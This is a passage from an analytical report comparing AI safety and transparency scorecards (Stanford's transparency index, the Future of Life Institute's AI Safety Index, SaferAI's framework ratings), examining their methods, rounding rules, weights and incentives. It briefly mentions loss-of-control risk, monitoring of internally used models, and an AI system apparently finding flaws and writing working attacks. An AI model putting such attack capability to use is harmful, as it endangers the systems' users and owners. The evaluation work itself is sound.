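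Mistral's 37-point drop is harder to interpret, because its flagship, its reporting method and the indicators all changed at once. Mistral released the weights for one flagship but not for the next, which is a real loss of openness but directly accounts for only one indicator. Anthropic's 5-point drop is small enough that the new list of indicators or the switch to a report compiled by outsiders could explain it.

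The cleanest measure would use only the nine unchanged indicators, giving 81 pairs of answers across nine companies. Wan and colleagues read these answers and give examples of progress and regress. A full count would show whether the examples are typical. For now, the evidence supports saying that several leading companies disclose less about particular subjects, but not that the industry became 17 points less transparent.

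The fall in participation is a separate sign of withdrawal that doesn't depend on the indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The team contacted 23 companies in 2025, up from 19, so part of the fall may come from approaching less willing companies. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

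Companies that did answer often explained why they withheld information. Google said that exact figures for computing power could help competitors or people with bad intentions work out how it builds its models. Anthropic's answer on 27 indicators was that the information was proprietary. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. These pressures could outweigh whatever a company gains from a better score.

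### Effort and strategy

The 2025 scores depended heavily on how much work a company put in. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because open companies are more willing to write reports. To see how much openness mattered, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as model weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests that writing the report itself added many points, though six indicators is a small sample.

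Companies also gained points by contesting their provisional scores. They corrected, clarified or updated their answers on an average of 19 indicators, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points, about a quarter of the final average. IBM seems to have studied the form most carefully, because almost all of its answers follow the format of the researchers' sample answers.

EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, had predicted something like this in a critique of the first edition. It called the index mostly a "pay-to-win game", in which companies could hire staff to write about every item without saying anything useful. The critics had a stake in the scores because they had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the rated models, or belonged to institutions that had. They rescored BLOOMZ at 85, while the highest official score in that edition was 54. Some of their complaints are still persuasive,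 such as their calculation that releasing a model's weights and training data, which they regard as the foundation of transparency in research, earned only 3 points out of 100.

Their prediction was half right, because effort did raise scores but the richest companies didn't take the top places. AI21 Labs and Writer, both start-ups, finished well ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta in 2025. The top three all sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers and engineers may want to know what is in a model before they build on it. In 2024, some companies told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

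Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, the five rated members of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for leading developers), all ranked in the middle, between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The earlier scores fit this idea. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, as Amazon rose from the bottom and Meta fell from the top.

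But there are simpler explanations. The five are in the middle partly because the researchers added companies that scored lower. Without the four newcomers and Mistral, they would hold the bottom five of eight places. They are also similar businesses, with large policy teams and valuable secrets, so they could score alike without thinking about their rank. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the five coordinated their answers.

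Goodhart's law fits parts of this record. Picking the top scorers partly means picking companies willing to fill in a long questionnaire, which is the regressional form of the law. The adversarial form is a risk because a company can name its best-documented model as its flagship, and the researchers can't confirm that it is the most important one. IBM's score of 95 may be an example of the extremal form, since it reflects a decision to complete the whole questionnaire, while a few extra points among companies scoring 30 or 40 may reflect how openly they usually work.

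Whether the causal form of Goodhart's law applies depends on the index's goal. The company Writer published its training emissions for the 2024 edition, and the figure is useful to the public even if Writer published it only to gain a point. Raising the score therefore achieves something if the goal is to inform the public, but if the goal is responsible conduct, the score can rise while conduct stays the same. No form of Goodhart's law explains why most scores fell in 2025, because the law describes people raising a measure at the expense of the goal. For companies such as Meta, the index seems to have been too weak an incentive to distort anything.

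### Transparency and safety

In the first edition of the index, Bommasani and colleagues argue that accountability requires transparency. An outsider who doesn't know which safety tests a company ran can't object that one is missing. They cite social media, arguing that secrecy about moderation and data sharing contributed to the massacres of Rohingya people in Myanmar and to the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. They expect a public score to give journalists, customers and legislators grounds for pressing companies.

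The researchers acknowledge that a precondition is not enough by itself, since organisations often don't change bad practices without public pressure or government scrutiny. EleutherAI objects instead that writing about possible harms doesn't count as transparency, just as a gun company isn't more transparent for handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. This objection is too broad for AI, where a company's own test results are often the only evidence of what its model can do, but it does apply to general discussions of risk.

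Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want companies and their critics to ask who needs a piece of information and what decision it would inform. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it.) Their example is Anthropic's reports on misuse, which help governments and other developers spot similar threats. The index does not prioritize information in this way, and gives the same score, one point, to a figure for the water used in training and an evaluation of the model's risks before release.

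IBM shows why the total is a poor proxy for safety. It scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, and put the cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that systems like GPT-4 cost hundreds of millions. IBM does not build the most capable models, so even complete information about Granite reveals little about the risk of a catastrophe. Companies were most secretive about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most of it. The index is therefore least informative about the models that are most likely to be dangerous. (The Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues say did not affect the results.)

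The index's safety indicators are more useful than the total score for comparing companies on safety. Ten of the 2025 indicators cover risks and the measures a company takes against them. IBM earned 9 of these points, Anthropic and OpenAI 7 each, Google 3, Meta 1 and xAI none. Writer, which came second overall, earned only 4. Ranking companies on these points would produce quite a different order from the published table, but it would still reflect only what they disclose, so a company would earn the same point for publishing alarming test results as for publishing reassuring ones.

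The index may also have prompted companies to disclose more about how they protect their model weights. The study of the White House commitments had found no public information on this from 11 of 16 companies. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed protective measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that the index prompted. The two studies rated different companies by different criteria, so the improvement is uncertain. Outsiders also can't tell from a company's description whether its security would prevent theft.

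No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. The next one could help separate the effect of the index from that of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues matched their data indicators to the official template, and they expect scores on training data to rise as a result. If those scores rise while scores on subjects the law doesn't cover stay flat, the law will deserve more of the credit than the index.

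## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index has experts grade the quality of companies' safety practices, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index rewards disclosure. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions since December 2024. As of early December 2026, the latest was the July 2026 edition. Anthropic has ranked first in every edition but has never received a grade above C+.

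### How the reviewers reach a grade

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly from a public leaderboard of the most capable models, but it also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

The index groups its 37 indicators into six domains. Risk assessment has six indicators, about tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders can check them. Current harms has nine, including safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military work. Safety frameworks has four, on the quality of a company's published policy. Existential safety has four, covering a company's strategy for keeping control of very powerful AI, its monitoring of models it uses internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Governance and accountability has four, three of them about whistleblowing. Information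 sharing has ten, ranging from whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models to how it lobbies on safety laws.

Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely make public, such as whistleblowing policies and the independence of outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

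Seven reviewers, most of them professors, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in every domain that matched their expertise. The institute set no weights within a domain, so a reviewer could count outside testing more than bug bounties. Each letter has a number, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. For example, if three reviewers give a company C, C+ and B- in a domain, its score is (2.0 + 2.3 + 2.7) / 3 = 2.33.

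The six domains count equally although they have different numbers of indicators. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up about 4.2% of the overall score (1/24), and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7% (1/60).

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
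|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
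| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Even the leaders have large gaps in risk assessment. For the models the institute looked at, no company ran a human uplift trial, which compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost no company had anyone independent review its safety tests, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers. OpenAI said that outside testing finished only after the model had been in broad use inside the company for some time.

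Grades were lowest for existential safety. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored above the rest only because they had done more research and supported outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another argued that interpretability should not be a company's main safety strategy, because "detection is not prevention", yet published interpretability research still counts in a company's favour. A D+ in this domain therefore mostly reflects how much relevant research a company has done, and is little evidence of whether its plan would work.

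The low grades also depend on how strict the reviewers are. They grade against absolute standards, some of them extremely demanding. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, told The Independent after the previous edition that he wanted proof that companies could cut the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the level required of nuclear reactors. A track record could not provide that proof, because it would take about 300 million years without a catastrophe. The proof would have to be an engineering argument, and no company has one. A reviewer who accepted weaker evidence could give the same documents higher grades.

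### Changes since the first edition

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies and had seven reviewers. United Nations University reported that Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, and xAI a D-. The institute added DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud that December and Mistral in 2026.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
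| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
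| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey replies | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The institute says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow a company over time, and the list has changed less than the transparency index's did. For Winter 2025, the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety and three indicators on voluntary commitments. In 2026 it added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Only Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have served on every review panel. Yoshua Bengio left after the first edition for lack of time.

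Even these modest changes make some trends hard to interpret. Between July and December 2025, DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and Z.ai's by 0.50, the two largest rises. In July, the Future of Life Institute had warned that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies, which face binding rules on AI and so have less reason to write voluntary policies. For the December edition, it gave the reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and Yi Zeng, a researcher based in Beijing, joined the panel.

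Z.ai and DeepSeek had also made real changes. Z.ai let outside testers publish their results without censorship, and DeepSeek's staff had begun to speak more openly about severe risks. But DeepSeek's risk-assessment score rose from 0 to 1.00 in an edition whose recommendations for the company still included setting up and publishing a basic risk-assessment process. Much of DeepSeek's rise probably came from reviewers judging the same company differently.

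Google DeepMind's rise of 0.32 is ambiguous for another reason. Its grade for safety frameworks went from D+ to C+, which accounts for roughly half of the increase. In the summer, the institute took its analysis of frameworks from SaferAI. In the winter, it used SaferAI's indicators but left all the scoring to its own reviewers. Google DeepMind also expanded its framework in between, and the published scores don't show how much of the higher grade came from that expansion and how much from the change in scoring.

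### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 between the last two editions, from 2.31 to 2.28, but its grade dropped from C+ to C because the institute rounds down. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to just under 2.7, and a C covers scores from 2.0 up to just under 2.3. The two grades are 0.3 apart on the scale, so the change in grade makes the fall look ten times as large as it was. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, more than twice as much, but its grade stayed the same.

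If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, OpenAI would have got a C+ both times. Anthropic would have got a B- both times, since 2.67 and 2.66 are closer to 2.7 than to 2.3. The much-repeated finding that no company did better than a C+ therefore also depends on the rounding rule. (The boundary seems to have confused the institute too, because the results chapter of its 2026 report still gives OpenAI a C+ next to the score of 2.28.)

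A difference of 0.03 is also too small to show that anything changed at OpenAI. If five reviewers grade each of the six domains and one of them marks OpenAI a full letter lower in a single domain, the overall score falls by 1/5 × 1/6, or about 0.033. Between these two editions, two reviewers left, one joined, and the institute added two indicators.

The domain grades are more informative than the overall grade, because larger changes cancelled out in the average. OpenAI's score for risk assessment fell from 3.00 to below 2.7, and its grades for governance and information sharing also fell, while its grades for current harms and existential safety each rose by one step. A reader who wants to know whether OpenAI tests its models more carefully than it used to can use the change in the risk assessment score and ignore the overall letter grade.

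### Giving existential safety more weight

Equal weights for the six domains are a choice, and one that a reader worried mainly about catastrophe might reject. Such a reader could give existential safety half of the total weight and each of the other five domains a tenth. The institute's 2026 table gives letters for the domains but no numbers, so the calculation has to use the value of each letter. For Anthropic, it is

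0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) = 2.05.

| Company | Published score | From letters, equal weights | From letters, existential safety at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.78 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.57 |

The middle column is lower than the published scores because each domain letter is already rounded down, so the effect of the new weights is the difference between the last two columns. All three companies lose between 0.3 and 0.5 points, and Anthropic loses the most, which cuts its lead over OpenAI from 0.45 to 0.27.

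The order stays the same, as it would under almost any other weights. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. OpenAI would come first only if risk assessment counted for nearly everything, because the institute says OpenAI leads in that domain, although both it and Anthropic have a C+.

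The order of the lower-ranked companies could easily change. Meta is ahead of Z.ai overall but well behind it on current harms. Without the current harms domain, xAI would probably pass both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. This is uncertain because an F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7, and each of the bottom five companies has at least three Fs, except Alibaba Cloud, which has two.

These checks test only the weights between domains. Outsiders cannot test the weights within a domain, because each reviewer chose their own and the institute does not publish them.

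### Practices, disclosures and danger

The reviewers grade how responsibly a company behaves, as far as outsiders can tell, not how dangerous its models are. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. Anthropic, for example, received the best grade even though it had built one of the most dangerous systems of the year. According to the institute's introduction, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks, in some cases for under $50 a run. When Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days.

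Wealth may be part of the explanation, since it can raise both a company's proxy score and its risk. The institute's chair, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that it was an interesting question whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had been at it longest, but he declined to speculate. If wealth explains much of the ranking, companies with higher grades could tend to be more dangerous, even if every improvement in a company's grade made that company a little safer.

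A low grade may also reflect limited disclosure more than bad practice. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it "must assume official reports are truthful". For example, Anthropic and Meta both reported that they had put most of their safety frameworks into operation, and the reviewers had no way to check. The institute leaves out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it, and it concedes that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

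Some of the governance grades were based on little evidence. Z.ai had no public whistleblowing policy and no reported case of retaliation against a whistleblower, and got an F. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, although the reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation there. For companies like Z.ai, some reviewers found nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported incidents. Either view is defensible, but outsiders can't distinguish a company with a clean record from one that nobody has investigated.

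Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks is also odd. It rose from a C+ (2.65) to a B- (at least 2.70), even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The rise may be tiny, and the new framework does have more detail on risk tiers, outside review and who is responsible. But the four indicators cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. None covers whether the company kept the promises in its previous framework, so a framework can become more thorough but less binding and still get a higher grade.

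The new indicator on military use may also have been applied inconsistently. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military work, but the reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic. They criticised the company over a reported link between its technology and an American strike on a school in Iran that killed about 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. Because the index has no fixed weights, the same indicator can count against one company and hardly affect another.

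### Points for answering the survey and for backing a ban

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern the institute's own activities. They record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Winter 2025 edition says that the Future of Life Institute issued the statement, but the 2026 edition describes it only as an open letter with a broad coalition behind it.

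The institute intends the survey to fill gaps in what companies publish. In their responses, OpenAI admitted that no written policy requires it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and Google DeepMind shared details of its whistleblowing policy. The institute also argues that publicly endorsing the statement commits a company to restraint, especially if its leaders sign.

The case for the survey is stronger than the case for the statement, because even an unflattering answer gives the reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have. The statement measures agreement with a policy the institute campaigns for. A company's leaders could run very careful tests and still oppose a ban, perhaps because they expect less careful developers to ignore it. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence yet will reply that a company's willingness to stop is the most relevant fact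 about it. That disagreement is about policy, and building one side of it into an indicator makes the grade less useful to readers who hold the other view.

Neither indicator affects a company's grades much. If the reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, going from F to A on one would add 4/60, or about 0.07, to the overall score. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive was the only head of a rated company to sign the statement, but it still got a D for information sharing. Its fifth place may still depend on these two indicators, because it leads Alibaba Cloud, which did neither, by 0.01.

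Answering the survey might also raise a company's grades in other domains by giving reviewers more to credit. In 2026, the five companies that answered averaged 1.83, and the four that didn't averaged 0.58. Meta answered for the first time and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. But in Summer 2025, the companies that answered averaged 1.32, slightly below the 1.46 average of those that didn't, and Anthropic came first without answering. The 2026 gap is probably mostly due to the leading companies having decided to take part by then.

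### The independence of the panel

The institute says it chose its reviewers, who are volunteers, for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Critics can still object that several share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One reviewer, Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the index's indicators include a company's stance on safety regulation. This doesn't make the grades wrong, since people who have thought hard about AI risk tend to have opinions about it. A panel with more sceptics would help show how much the grades depend on those opinions.

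There is less sign of favouritism towards particular companies. According to The American Bazaar, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was an early supporter of the institute. xAI's grade nevertheless fell from a D- in the first edition to an F in the latest.

Keeping individual grades confidential is a more serious weakness than the panel's opinions. The institute publishes all the evidence it gave the reviewers, so anyone can look for mistakes or omissions, but it doesn't publish each reviewer's grades. An average of 2.0 could come from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or differed so widely that the average is almost meaningless. The White House study and the first transparency index both reported how often their scorers agreed. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

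### How grades are supposed to create incentives

Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to rush out products before their competitors do. The Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to counterbalance this incentive by making safety practices visible and comparable, which creates "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Tegmark has called the hoped-for result a race to the top.

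For the index to change a company's behavior, a bad grade has to hurt the company more than slowing down would. Customers might go elsewhere, talented researchers might turn down job offers, or legislators might take an interest. Tegmark seems to doubt that bad grades hurt companies that much. He told Krishan that people inside the companies feel trapped, that any company that stopped would lose out to its competitors, and that the only real solution is binding standards for everyone. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, said in the same article that corporate self-governance was not enough on its own.

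If they are right, the index may do more good by persuading legislators than by shaming companies. Such a diffuse contribution would be among the hardest to trace, because a legislator who votes for a safety law will have read many other things.

The companies' public replies suggest that they felt little shame. After the Winter 2025 edition, OpenAI told The Independent that it was working with independent experts on safeguards and testing its models rigorously, and Google pointed to its safety framework. In these replies, neither company disputed a particular grade or promised a change.

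Mistral gave Axios a more substantial answer in 2026, saying that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because the businesses that use such models decide which safety controls to build in. This is fair for some indicators, such as the one on stopping users from removing safeguards by further training. It doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, since a company can protect whistleblowers whatever it does with its weights. It also doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

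### Whether any company has changed because of the index

The index's best-documented effect is that more companies answer its survey. Three companies answered in Summer 2025 and five in each of the next two editions, with Anthropic and Google DeepMind joining first and Meta later. The institute listed Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's replies as progress in transparency, and it can take credit for the new information because the survey would not exist without the index. Tegmark told Axios that the rise in participation "shows that they care", and it does show at least that the companies thought the survey was worth some staff time.

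Whistleblowing policies are the most promising case of a change in practice. In Summer 2025, OpenAI was the only rated company that had published its full policy, and the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same. By December, Anthropic had shared details through the survey and promised a public version. It had published one by June 2026, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not.

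The timing fits, but other causes are plausible. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, so AI companies had to think about the subject anyway. OpenAI had published its own policy only after journalists revealed restrictive clauses in its agreements with staff, so press coverage can produce this change without a scorecard. Even if the index alone caused Anthropic's decision, it influenced one company out of four.

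Other recommendations had no visible effect. The institute told Zhipu AI in 2025 to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul, and a year later the company still had not. Thresholds in the published frameworks are still rarely quantitative, despite repeated advice to make them measurable.

Some practices got worse after the institute praised them. In Summer 2025, it credited Anthropic with running the only human uplift trial and with not training on its users' data. That August, Anthropic began training on customers' conversations by default, and in the next two editions, no company had run an uplift trial on its rated model.

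Tegmark also told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he didn't name any company or practice. In its lists of each company's progress, the institute doesn't credit the index with any change beyond fuller disclosure. So there is no public evidence that a company changed how it tests, secures or releases its models because of the index.

The institute could test for such an effect using the several recommendations it writes for each company in every edition. It could publish a random half of them, seal the other half, and check a year later how many of each the companies had followed. If they had followed 12 of 40 published recommendations and 9 of 40 sealed ones, the best estimate would be that publication led to three changes. One year's numbers would be too small to prove much, but the institute could combine results from several editions. The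 drawback is that it would have to withhold some good advice for a year.

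## SaferAI's framework ratings and how far the scorecards agree

METR's count shows only which companies have published a safety framework. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores the same 12 frameworks on their content. It publishes every individual score and the reasons for it, so outsiders can check its ratings more closely than those in the AI Safety Index.

### From a checklist to a score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains SaferAI's method, which uses 65 weighted criteria based on risk management principles from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria form four groups of equal weight. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and what would show that a model exceeds that limit. Risk treatment covers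 safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

With 12 companies, this makes 780 scores. For each score, the team published quotations from the company's framework, the team's reasoning, and suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in total. A score can be 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider".

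One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. Nobody independently rescored the frameworks, so SaferAI has no rate of agreement between scorers, unlike the study of the White House commitments and the first transparency index.

SaferAI rates, for example, a company's risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk it is willing to accept, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing over $500 million in damage. Three criteria cover how well the company defines this tolerance. The easiest to meet requires a limit, which can be described in words, for each kind of risk in the company's framework. The next requires probabilities, and the hardest requires numbers for both probability and severity.

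Meta got the highest score on the easiest criterion, 75%, for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent. One of these is widespread economic damage from automated scams, though Meta doesn't say what counts as widespread. xAI gave figures for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but got only 50% because it set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

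Meta also got 10% on the second criterion for writing that it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits, which seems generous. Every company got 0% on the third. Meta's score for defining its tolerance is therefore

(75 + 10 + 0) / 3 ≈ 28%.

This counts for 80% of the section on risk tolerance. The other 20% is for the process by which a company sets its tolerance, where Meta got nothing, so its score for the section is about 22%. The section makes up 35% of risk analysis and evaluation. Meta scored 29% on the other 65%, which gives

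0.35 × 22 + 0.65 × 29 ≈ 27%

for the group. A quarter of that, or a little under 7 points, goes towards Meta's overall score of 21%.

A framework that covers fewer dangers can still score high on risk tolerance, because SaferAI counts missing major risks against a company's score for risk identification instead. According to SaferAI's published reasons, xAI lost marks for not setting a limit for loss of control, which its framework includes. Meta didn't need such a limit because its framework doesn't mention loss of control.

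### The 2026 scores

SaferAI has published several sets of ratings, and they are not all comparable. It graded the first set, from October 2024, out of 5. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post introducing that system, every company was still far from the "strong" range above 4. In July 2025, SaferAI switched to percentages and began rating only the frameworks, not other documents such as research papers. Anthropic came first with 35%.

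The scores below are from the 2026 revision of the paper by Stelling and colleagues. It covers newer frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind, but it still rates Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
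| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

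The median score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational because other industries developed these practices over decades. So they also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matches the best of the 12 on every criterion.

The revised paper gives two figures for the peer ceiling, 54% in the summary and 51% in the discussion and conclusion. The correct figure is 54%, the average of the ceilings for the four groups (47%, 39%, 54% and 75%). The discussion uses 28% for risk analysis and evaluation instead of the summary's 39%, which lowers the average to 51%. OpenAI's score in that group is 28%, so someone probably entered the best single company's result by mistake.

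Either figure is about three times the median, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that much better frameworks are feasible. This is reasonable, but the ceiling is somewhat inflated because the highest of 12 scores will often be one where the scorer was generous, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Also, on 24 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI has the best score. The researchers suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

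G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, as SaferAI discloses several times in the paper. Even if the scorers were completely fair, G42 had an advantage because its advisers knew what SaferAI looks for. For example, one of the 65 criteria is having a formal risk committee of managers. G42 was the only company with one and scored 90%, while the next-best company scored 25%. Under SaferAI's weights, removing G42 would lower the peer ceiling by about 1.5 points.

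### Promises and conduct

SaferAI reads the frameworks closely, so it catches changes that a count of frameworks would miss. In February 2025, xAI committed in a draft framework to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications, and it replaced "would" with "may" throughout. SaferAI lowered xAI's scores on outside testing, incident handling and information sharing.

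Even a close reading of a framework can't show whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a framework describes the right processes, not whether those processes are any good. A company can score well for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. It can also promise outside audits but hire auditors who lack expertise or independence.

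The scorers looked only at frameworks, but the scale misleadingly describes a score of 75% as one where "implementation appears thorough". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) accordingly told readers that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. Amazon has the highest score for protecting models against theft, at 74%, compared with 40% for Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon may well have excellent security, but it earned this score by describing its security in nearly three pages of detail, including the names of its encryption standards.

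xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 shows how far a promise and a company's conduct can diverge. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released the model without a model card. The draft had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and in August xAI published a final framework without those thresholds. xAI nevertheless has 75% on the criterion for reporting its risks publicly, which is the joint highest score. Even if SaferAI had given it 0% there, xAI's overall score would have fallen by only 0.3 points, because that criterion has about 0.4% of the total weight.

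The promise to stop if safeguards aren't ready has a weight of about 3%. SaferAI gave Anthropic half marks for it under the policy it rated. If Anthropic's 2026 policy got no marks for the promise and the same marks for everything else, the company would lose about 1.6 points out of 100. That would probably put it just behind OpenAI, but most readers would consider the retreat from the promise a bigger change than a 1.6-point drop suggests. Measures against loss of control have a weight of less than 4%, compared with 5% for auditing, even though the paper notes that some researchers consider loss of control a particularly severe risk.

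### The assumed link to risk

Stelling and colleagues write that raising the median framework to the peer ceiling could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". They don't test this assumption, and the ratings aren't evidence about risk without it.

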